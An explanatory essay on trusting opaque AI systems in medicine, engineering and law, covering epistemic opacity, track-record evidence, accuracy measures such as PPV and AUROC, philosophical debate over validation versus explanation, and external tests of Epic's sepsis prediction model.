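# Trust in opaque AI systems in medicine, engineering and other high-stakes professions

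## Opaque systems and how professionals normally check their tools

A system is opaque when its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The user may be a doctor reading a risk score, an engineer reading a predicted stress or a lawyer reading a draft brief. Many systems now in professional use are opaque because they are statistical, meaning that a computer fitted their rules to past examples and nobody wrote them down. Such systems are already common in some professions. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey of United States federal judges in which more than 60% of the 112 respondents used at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research.

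Suppose a structural engineer has to size a steel beam that spans 6 metres between two supports and carries 10 kilonewtons on every metre. The total load is 60 kilonewtons, so each support pushes up with 30 kilonewtons. The engineer imagines a cut at the middle and adds up the turning effects there. The support contributes 30 × 3 = 90 kilonewton-metres, and the load on that half of the beam, centred 1.5 metres from the cut, takes off 30 × 1.5 = 45 kilonewton-metres. The beam must therefore resist a bending moment of 45 kilonewton-metres, and dividing that by the stress the steel can safely carry gives the size of section to order. This is a first-principles model, one built from stated laws whose steps a person can inspect. A colleague can redo the calculation to find any mistake, and can dispute the assumptions (the load, the grade of steel) because they are written down too.

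A radiologist reading a mammogram might see a neural network's cancer score of 87 out of 100 beside the image. The radiologist can study the image, compare it with last year's or order a biopsy, but none of these shows how the network arrived at 87. The network provides no working or stated assumptions to check. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, the score may reflect a faint pattern that human eyes miss or a quirk of the scanner, and the radiologist can't tell which from the score alone.

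### How training produces numbers without reasons

A neural network is a long chain of small arithmetic steps. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed function that acts roughly as a threshold. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how researchers set the weights. They collect examples with known answers, such as scans labelled 1 for cancer and 0 for none. They give the weights starting values, run the scans through the network and measure the error with a loss function. If the network outputs 0.30 for a scan labelled 1, the squared loss is (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. An algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. The output might rise to 0.31, which would lower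 the loss to 0.476. The algorithm repeats this over all the examples many times. The researchers then try the network on a test set kept out of training. If it does well, they accept it. If not, they change the settings and start again.

The procedure for training a network is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program it themselves. The trained network is harder to interpret. A weight has a value of −0.0137 because many small corrections, each made to improve the network's average performance on the examples, happened to produce it. Nobody chose that value to represent the density of tissue or the sharpness of an edge. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), a network's intermediate quantities may also have no clear meaning,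 even for scientists in the field.

Unlike the result of an engineer's beam calculation, a trained network also depends on chance details of its training. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) notes that different starting weights or tiny changes in the training data, including the order of the examples, can lead to a different network. Two versions of a system may then perform about equally well overall but disagree about a particular person, a pattern that *Beyond accuracy* (2026) describes for AI in public services.

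### Three sources of opacity

The usual philosophical term is epistemic opacity, which comes from work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all.

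Humphreys was writing about opacity caused by complexity. The scientist who runs a simulation may know every equation in it, but the computer carries out so many operations so fast that no group of people could reproduce them. Much engineering software is opaque in this way even though it is based on stated laws. Engineers have ways of dealing with this, such as rerunning a simulation on a finer grid to see whether the answer changes.

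Learning from data is a separate source of opacity. A person could follow every step of a trained network's arithmetic and still not find a reason for its output, because the steps do not correspond to stated mechanisms. But models learned from data are not always opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that a computer learned from criminal records, which anyone can read because it consists of three if-then rules about age and number of past crimes.

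The remaining source of opacity is trade secrecy, which can hide even a simple formula. Rudin's three rules predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so a typing error in 1% of entries would put at least one mistake in more than half of the completed forms. It also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, though they could have seen it in a published formula.

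A medical tool can be opaque even with few inputs. FRAX, a calculator from the University of Sheffield, estimates a patient's chance of a major fracture within ten years. According to *An overview of the use of the fracture risk assessment tool*, its inputs are seven yes-or-no risk factors, age, sex, body mass index and, where available, bone density. But *Concerns about Race and Ethnicity within the United States Fracture Risk Assessment* (Mayer, Keevil and Hansen, 2022) reports that the developers had never published the coefficients, so outsiders had to test the calculator with invented patients. Mayer and colleagues entered a 65-year-old woman with a previous wrist fracture and got a ten-year risk of 21% if she was White and 9.6% if she was Black. They traced the gap to a correction factor that the developers had applied to the finished model without testing whether race predicted fractures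 once the other inputs were known.

Opacity is thus relative to a person, a point that *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) draws from Humphreys's definition. FRAX is presumably clear enough to the people who hold the coefficients. Opacity also comes in degrees, and the philosopher Claus Beisbart proposes measuring it by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. The remedy depends on the source of the opacity. Publication removes opacity that comes from secrecy, but publishing the weights of a large network still leaves readers with millions of numbers to interpret. Wood and Rebera (2026) also observe, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, that a developer may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it.

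### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of expecting a system to help its user in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trustworthiness, as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) stresses, is a property of the system itself, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts the system.

How much people trust a tool often differs from how much they rely on it. A junior doctor may distrust a risk score but follow it anyway because the ward has no alternative. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affected how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. Patients and clients are helped or harmed by that reliance. Researchers now use the standard of *appropriate* reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate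 Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A doctor who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will do well on average but won't meet this standard, because she isn't distinguishing good advice from bad. There is little evidence about how professionals perform, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

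Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust an AI system. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, imagines a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday. He relies on her to do it again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. The accounts Hatherley draws on say that trust requires goodwill or some motive to look after the other person's interests, and software has no motives. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust less strictly. In their definition, a user trusts a system if the user has something to lose and believes that the system will behave as some explicit or implicit contract requires. Much of this disagreement is about the word "trust", since Hatherley accepts that AI can be reliable, and Jacovi and colleagues still have to ask when the user's belief is warranted. Hatherley's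 concern about responsibility does not depend on how trust is defined. When an AI system's misdiagnosis kills a patient, people look to the designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician for someone to blame, and the clinician may have had no way to inspect how the system works.

### Checking an output and checking a record

There are two ways to find out whether to rely on an answer. An output check judges a single output on its own merits, whatever produced it. An engineer does this by recomputing a bending moment, and a lawyer does it by looking up every case that a draft cites. Track-record evidence shows that a system has usually been right on similar past cases. A hospital can get this evidence by comparing a year of cancer scores with biopsy results, even if no one understands the network that produced the scores.

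In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association tells lawyers to verify AI output as much as the tool and the task require. Lawyers may verify less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", as quoted by Williams.

Checking a system's output requires an independent way to find the answer, and sometimes there is no easy one. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. A lawyer can catch the invented citation by looking it up, but nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so finding it means redoing the research that the tool was supposed to save. The same is true of a tumour that the software fails to flag on a scan.

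A different weakness of a track record is that it describes a group of cases, while the professional has to judge a single one. A doctor who knows only that a system is right 95% of the time can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient. It helps to know how accuracy varies between kinds of case. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time overall, no better than chance, but is right more often for some kinds of case than for others. A loan officer who knows which applicants it scores accurately can use it for them and ignore it for the rest. The severity of mistakes and the chance of catching them before they do harm also matter, but Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail and neither of these. Anyone who relies on a track record also depends on which cases its compilers chose and how they determined the right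 answers. Even so, Hatherley and colleagues argue that information about a system's reliability can help a clinician justify accepting or overriding an output that nobody can explain.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Track records in medicine usually consist of a few standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. A doctor looking at an alert needs this figure most, and it can be surprisingly low.

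If 3% of 1,000 patients are ill, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 24 of the 30 ill patients. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 970 well patients, which is 97.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 24 ÷ 121, or about 20%. About four in five alerts are false because well patients outnumber ill ones by more than thirty to one. In a clinic where 30% of patients are ill, the same model would produce 240 true alerts and 70 false ones per thousand patients, for a PPV of about 77%. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is an even worse guide, because the model scores 89.7% in the first group while a rule that never flags anybody would score 97%.

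Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the hospital sets the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but produces more false alerts. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the illness above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not account for how common the illness is, so a model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms.

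All these figures describe the cases on which they were measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and the cases on which it is now used. For example, an app trained on a commuter's term-time mornings might normally predict the driving time to within three minutes. In the school holidays, when the roads are empty, it would still predict 40 minutes for a drive that takes 25, and nothing on the screen would look different. Jacovi and colleagues describe a medical model that classifies samples well when they resemble its training data and poorly when they have features that were rare there. Force balance still holds when conditions change. The load on a beam may change, but the engineer writes the assumed load at the top of the calculation.

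Professionals have long used tools that they do not fully understand. Few doctors who read a blood potassium result could explain the electrode that measured it, and doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked. Philosophers have since used the drug example in an argument about AI. Humphreys himself calls it a long-standing question whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what happens inside it. Opacity alone therefore cannot rule a system out. Laboratories check their analysers by running samples of known concentration through them, which gives staff track-record evidence that they renew all the time. Staff also know from the chemistry what will cause false readings. For example, burst red cells leak potassium into the sample and raise the result. Nobody can work out the equivalent sources of error from the weights of a network that scores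 mammograms, so people have to discover its failures by testing.

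## Whether a good track record can replace understanding

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued that opaque AI can be acceptable in medicine because poorly understood drugs already are. For nearly a century nobody could explain how aspirin worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood, but few people think patients should have gone without either drug in the meantime. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, examine the comparison in detail and accept much of it.

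London grants that structural engineers can explain their decisions, because they know the relevant causes almost completely. Medical knowledge is less complete, and confident explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than explanation in fields like this, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

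The argument has four steps:

1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody understands if good trials have shown that it works.
2. An opaque AI system resembles such a treatment in the ways that matter, so testing can show that it works too.
3. If testing has shown that a system is accurate, a doctor has good reason to believe its output about the patient in front of her.
4. A doctor who has good reason to believe an output may act on it.

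Hardly anyone disputes the claim about drugs. People disagree about whether software is like a drug, whether a general track record supports a belief about one patient, and whether such a belief is enough to act on.

### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applied the idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extended it to medicine. In its example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right because a reliable algorithm produced it, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

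Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and real data, and check that a result does not depend on an arbitrary modelling choice. They can also draw on the past successes and failures of similar methods, and on expert judgement.

A high accuracy score is therefore not enough even for reliabilists. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It reached an AUROC of 0.95, and its accuracy dropped to 48% when Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly shuffled labels, so it had detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still rejects its classifications, because crime is a legal and social category and no established theory of crime connects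 it to the curve of a mouth. The network's success at separating the two sets is not a reason to believe that a stranger is a criminal.

### The case for requiring an explanation

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls London's side the Validation View, which holds that it is enough for a system to pass the usual safety and reliability tests for drugs and devices. Holm defends the Explanation View, which holds that the clinician must also have an explanation of why the system produced a particular output.

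Holm's objection is hard to dismiss because it holds even if a validated system is probably right. Holm argues that this is not enough for the conversation a doctor must have with a patient. In an example borrowed from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can describe the side effects and quote the system's accuracy, but can't explain why this option should do better than a smaller operation. The ideal of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the evidence together, seems to require that explanation. Holm limits the claim to decisions of this kind and accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for some others.

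Hatherley and colleagues also worry that a doctor who has no explanation for an AI system's output can't tell whether bias produced it, and has no rational way to settle the matter if she disagrees. If she disagreed with a colleague, she could ask him what he had noticed.

Durán and Jongsma reply that explanations of opaque systems usually come from a second program, such as one that draws a heat map over a scan. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that the heat map shows what drove the result. If the second program is also opaque, the doctor faces the same problem again. This reply does not apply to models that people can read directly, like Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest. Grote compares the responses to opacity in medicine and considers building such models the most promising. A hospital can do this only where a readable model performs well enough.

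### Whether software is like a drug

A drug trial tests whether a drug works, and also finds out which patients it helps and at what dose. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that developers should supply the same kind of information with software, including the data and equipment behind the system, its performance in different groups of patients, and the exact job it is for. A hospital could then judge whether its own patients and machines are similar enough for the results to apply.

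Their most striking example is a cancer study that Poore and colleagues published in 2020. A machine-learning system seemed to recognise cancers from traces of microbial DNA in tumour samples, with an accuracy of 95% to 100%. In 2023 Gihawi and colleagues showed that the result was an artefact. Databases of microbial genomes contain many mislabelled human sequences, and the original analysis had matched human DNA from the tumours to these sequences. Some of the microbes it named live in extreme environments and had never been found in people. The case partly supports London, because researchers could expose the mistake without understanding the inside of the model. But it also shows that near-perfect accuracy does not rule out such a mistake.

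Drug trials also compare how patients fare with and without the drug, while most accuracy studies only compare a system's outputs with labels, which are often the opinions of experts. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that such labels can be unstable, using the example of software that classifies plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose a blood cancer. Even a correct output doesn't help a patient if it changes nothing about the treatment. London himself wants more testing, with developers comparing systems with standard care in forward-looking trials that measure outcomes patients care about. The comparison with drugs is fair for a system that has passed such a trial, but much weaker for one that has only scored well on stored records.

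A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, but software has to work with new scanners, record systems and patients. Ratti and Zuchowski mention a system that learned to recognise COVID-19 from its early symptoms. The system would get worse as the virus mutated and the symptoms changed. Durán thinks some systems may be reliable only locally. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's cancer treatment program, Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors, though the doctors may not always have been right. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning score, did worse in outside tests than its developer had reported.

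The purpose of a system matters as much as the place. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. London points out that the network was accurate about the risk of death under normal treatment. It would have been dangerous only if used to decide who needed treatment, and nobody had validated it for that purpose.

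### Which group a patient belongs to

Suppose a cancer score is right for 95% of the patients in a large test, including 98% of the women and 82% of the people with kidney disease. The next patient is a woman with kidney disease, and the test included only four women like her. All three percentages are correct and each describes a group she belongs to, so it is unclear which one applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains that narrowing the group doesn't solve it, because a group of people identical to her in every way would be empty.

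Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when a hospital makes many predictions. Suppose two models both fit the outcomes in every group the hospital has checked, but one gives a certain 400 patients a 30% risk of readmission and the other gives them 10%. The hospital can treat those patients as a new group and count how many return. If 116 (29%) do, the second model is wrong about the group, and its developers can correct it. Two equally well-supported models therefore can't keep disagreeing about large numbers of people. The hospital can't check a single patient's risk this way, because that patient either returns or does not.

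London's side can fairly answer that drugs and human doctors face the same difficulty, since the patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials. But partial understanding often shows which differences matter. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug will lower the dose for someone with kidney disease, even if the trials enrolled few such people. With an opaque score, she has no comparable way to tell whether the kidney disease, the patient's age or the make of the scanner makes the score less reliable. More testing in subgroups can make up for this only where there are enough patients to test.

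### From a reliable output to a decision

How far a doctor should trust an alert also depends on her own evidence about the case. Suppose a system raises 1,000 cancer alerts and 900 are correct. Radiologists see something suspicious in 850 of the flagged scans, and 820 of those alerts are correct. They see nothing suspicious in the other 150, and 80 of those alerts are correct. A radiologist who finds nothing on a flagged scan should therefore put the chance of cancer at about 53%, well below the system's overall accuracy of 90%. To know this, she would need a record that includes doctors' independent opinions, which a test of the software alone does not provide.

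As Durán and Jongsma themselves insist, even a well-founded belief does not settle what to do. They describe an algorithm that predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics as soon as the risk rose, while others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never fall ill. Both groups put safety first and could accept the same prediction. The last step of the argument is therefore false as it stands, but not because of opacity, since a doctor with a transparent prediction would face the same choice.

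### Reasons for the patient, and the opacity of doctors

This gives Durán and Jongsma a reply to the breast cancer example. They argue that the patient needs to discuss the treatments and what each would mean for her life, and that her doctor can lead that discussion without explaining the algorithm. They attribute the problem in such cases to a lack of choice, and suggest that systems offer several suitable treatments with their risks. This answers part of Holm's objection, because if a woman asks what removing the second breast would achieve, her doctor may be able to give a good answer from ordinary medical knowledge. But if the system's ranking is the only reason to prefer the operation, her doctor should say so, and she can then decide how much weight to give a validated ranking.

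London's side also asks why software should meet a standard that doctors do not. Experienced clinicians rely on intuitions they can't fully put into words, and Hatherley and colleagues note that experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. Zohny takes the comparison further in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, describing AMIE, a Google system based on a language model that writes out its reasoning and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. In a blinded comparison using simulated patients, reviewers found that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed the guidelines, against 75% to 81% for primary care doctors. Zohny warns that the written reasoning may be a justification made up afterwards, and puts more weight on the citations because doctors can look them up.

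Comparing AI systems with doctors shows that it is unreasonable to demand that a system reveal its inner mechanism, since no doctor can do that either. The comparison gives less support to the claim that accuracy is enough. Patients do not rely on a doctor's success rate alone, which they seldom know, but also on training, professional rules and the chance to ask questions. A doctor who hears about a forgotten allergy can change a prescription, even if the intuition behind it was obscure, but a risk score with no field for allergies cannot take the allergy into account.

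### Trust as a set of testable promises

If reliance rests on evidence, someone has to specify what evidence is needed and what happens when it is no longer good. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, March 2026) proposes treating trust as a contract of three explicit promises, which the developer makes and supports with evidence. The hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer check that evidence once a year, and again whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. The contract is a professional agreement and does not settle legal liability.

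| Promise | Evidence | Breach | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Overall accuracy and calibration | Either departs materially from its level at deployment | Recalibrate, retrain or suspend |
| Scope and equity | The same measures for each relevant group of patients | Results for a group depart materially from that level | Recalibrate, exclude the group or suspend |
| Shift and uncertainty | Measures of how unsure the model is, and how often it declines to answer | These measures depart materially from that level | Retrain, check again or suspend |

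Calibration means that predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of recovery, about 80 should recover. If only 65 do, the gap is 15 percentage points. A common summary figure averages these gaps across confidence levels, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

Kelly illustrates the scheme with PrISM, a prototype that screens patients for a Danish online mental health service, using data from 1,068 people. Its calibration error was about 4%. Under one possible rule, it would pass a case to a clinician whenever its uncertainty exceeded that of 95% of the validation cases. When Kelly added noise to the data, the uncertainty measure rose, as expected. The demonstration used past records, and PrISM is an interpretable model, so the scheme has not yet been shown to work on the opaque systems that need it most.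 Each hospital must also decide how large a departure counts as a breach. Still, the scheme turns "this system is reliable" into claims that a hospital could show to be false.

### How much a clean record can prove

The number of cases in a track record limits how low a failure rate it can support. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, each independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Statisticians commonly rule out a failure rate if it would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so 300 clean cases rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, a result known as the rule of three.

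The same calculation applies to drugs. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a certain side effect, its true rate could still be just under one in 1,000. The limit is much higher for subgroups. If only 12 of the 300 cases without a failure were people with kidney disease, their failure rate could still be as high as 22%. (The shortcut gives 25% because it is rough for small numbers.) A single failure among the 300 raises the overall limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. After a substantial software update, the old cases may no longer count.

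A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable for a tool whose output a doctor will check, and a few hundred cases can support that claim. For the most catastrophic failures in aircraft, engineers aim for less than one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this from a track record alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one machine running continuously, or more than 340 years for a thousand machines. A structural engineer who wants a beam to be that safe tests samples of the steel, calculates the stresses from force balance, adds a safety margin and relies on the laws of mechanics to cover the loads that nobody has tried.

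## Testing accuracy in the hospital where a system will be used

A hospital warning score needs a far shorter track record than an aircraft part, and a large hospital sees enough patients to measure the score's error rate within months. External validation means testing a model on people or places whose data were not used to build it. One product, the Epic Sepsis Model, has been through enough of these tests to show how much accuracy can vary between hospitals and how much the results depend on the testers' counting method.

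### The Michigan test

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a regression, roughly a weighted sum of items in the patient's record. It was opaque to outsiders because the formula was proprietary, though Epic said its customers had "complete transparency".

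Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended range. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases. It raised alerts on 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis.

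| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The PPV is 843 ÷ 6,971, or about 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The sensitivity is 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%. Doctors were already treating most of the 843. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors were late in treating about one in 38 flagged patients.

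Epic disputed the study. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes the company as saying that the threshold suited a rapid response team looking broadly for possible cases, and that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Epic also cited the 183 patients it said the model would have caught. It told Tech Brew (2021) that the test lacked the "validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals must do before they switch the model on. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, as Epic suggests, but it would also have missed more cases than the 1,709 the model missed in the study. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

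### Who had sepsis, and when

Differing definitions of sepsis explain more of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used criteria closer to the federal government's and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. A later study elsewhere, which used diagnosis codes, supports him. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that it measured an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model, at the top of Epic's range.

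The choice of definition matters because an alert is useful only if it comes before the doctor has identified the problem. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Michigan researchers tested for this on a second set of about 77,000 admissions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team included scores from the whole stay. That fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 47%, slightly worse than guessing, for scores from before treatment began.

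### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic says it began work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Version 2 combines many small decision trees. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals between them were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

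Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had retrained version 2 of the model and switched it on. To compare the sites, they found the score threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | PPV at that score | Visits with sepsis |
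|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

Version 2 did better at every site than version 1, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy on scores from before clinicians had acted (0.80 to 0.90), so it seems to have fixed the worst fault of version 1. The differences between sites are still large. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but catching the same share in Michigan requires a threshold of 14, so a Michigan hospital that used Emory's threshold would miss many more patients. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

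The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore early scores if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. A threshold that detects 60% of the remaining cases there detects only about 42% of the total.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

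A model that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes can make hundreds for one patient, so testers have to choose whether to measure accuracy per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of the sepsis model both ways on 31,951 stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

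The per-patient method reduces each stay to a single number. For a patient who develops sepsis, this is the highest score from the eight hours before onset. For anyone else, it is the highest score from the whole stay. The per-prediction method uses a score for each hour of the stay. It compares the highest score from the past two hours with whether sepsis began within the next eight.

Suppose the alert threshold is 25. A woman has surgery, and her score reaches 40 that evening although she has no infection. It falls to 10, then climbs to 30 a few hours before she develops sepsis on the third day. The per-patient method keeps only the 30 and records a correct alert. The per-prediction method also counts the 40 as a false alert, which would have brought a nurse to her bedside unnecessarily.

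Short stays among patients without sepsis also make the per-patient figure look better. At Tufts, half of these patients went home within five hours, enough time for only about 20 scores. A week's stay would produce 672, with many more chances for one to cross the threshold by accident. The hourly comparison is also harder because, by the second day, most people with minor complaints have left, and the model has to pick out the next sepsis case from patients who are all fairly ill.

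Other studies found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. Wong and colleagues' AUROCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.85 when they counted predictions over the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues' fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Tufts used Epic's general version without local retraining and averaged its results hour by hour, and either choice could have lowered its figure. The results for false alarms were more similar. The PPV per prediction was about 4% at Tufts, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and between 3% and 5% in the four health systems.

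The figure a hospital needs depends on how it will use the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the per-patient figure is roughly right. If every alert interrupts a nurse, the per-prediction figure is closer to what the nurse will experience. Many hospitals try to limit interruptions by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, as Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms muted later alerts that mattered.

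### Models that travel badly and one that travelled well

Epic sells other predictive models, and Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, pooled 22 outside tests of them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Version 1 of the sepsis model averaged 0.65. The end-of-life model averaged 0.76, compared with Epic's figure of 0.89, and the model for missed appointments averaged 0.62, compared with 0.77. Epic's index of general deterioration averaged 0.79, close to Epic's figure of 0.80.

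Accuracy varied widely around these averages. In one study of version 1 across nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the tests concerned its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate and adapt models locally. Epic is right, and it is also conceding that a hospital can't tell from Epic's own figures how well a model will work there.

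Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University built from its own records and has used since November 2018, did much better outside Duke than version 1 of Epic's model did at new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio, two of them not attached to a hospital, and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. The network is in principle far more opaque than version 1 of Epic's model, which was a regression, so a model's opacity is a poor guide to how well it will transfer.

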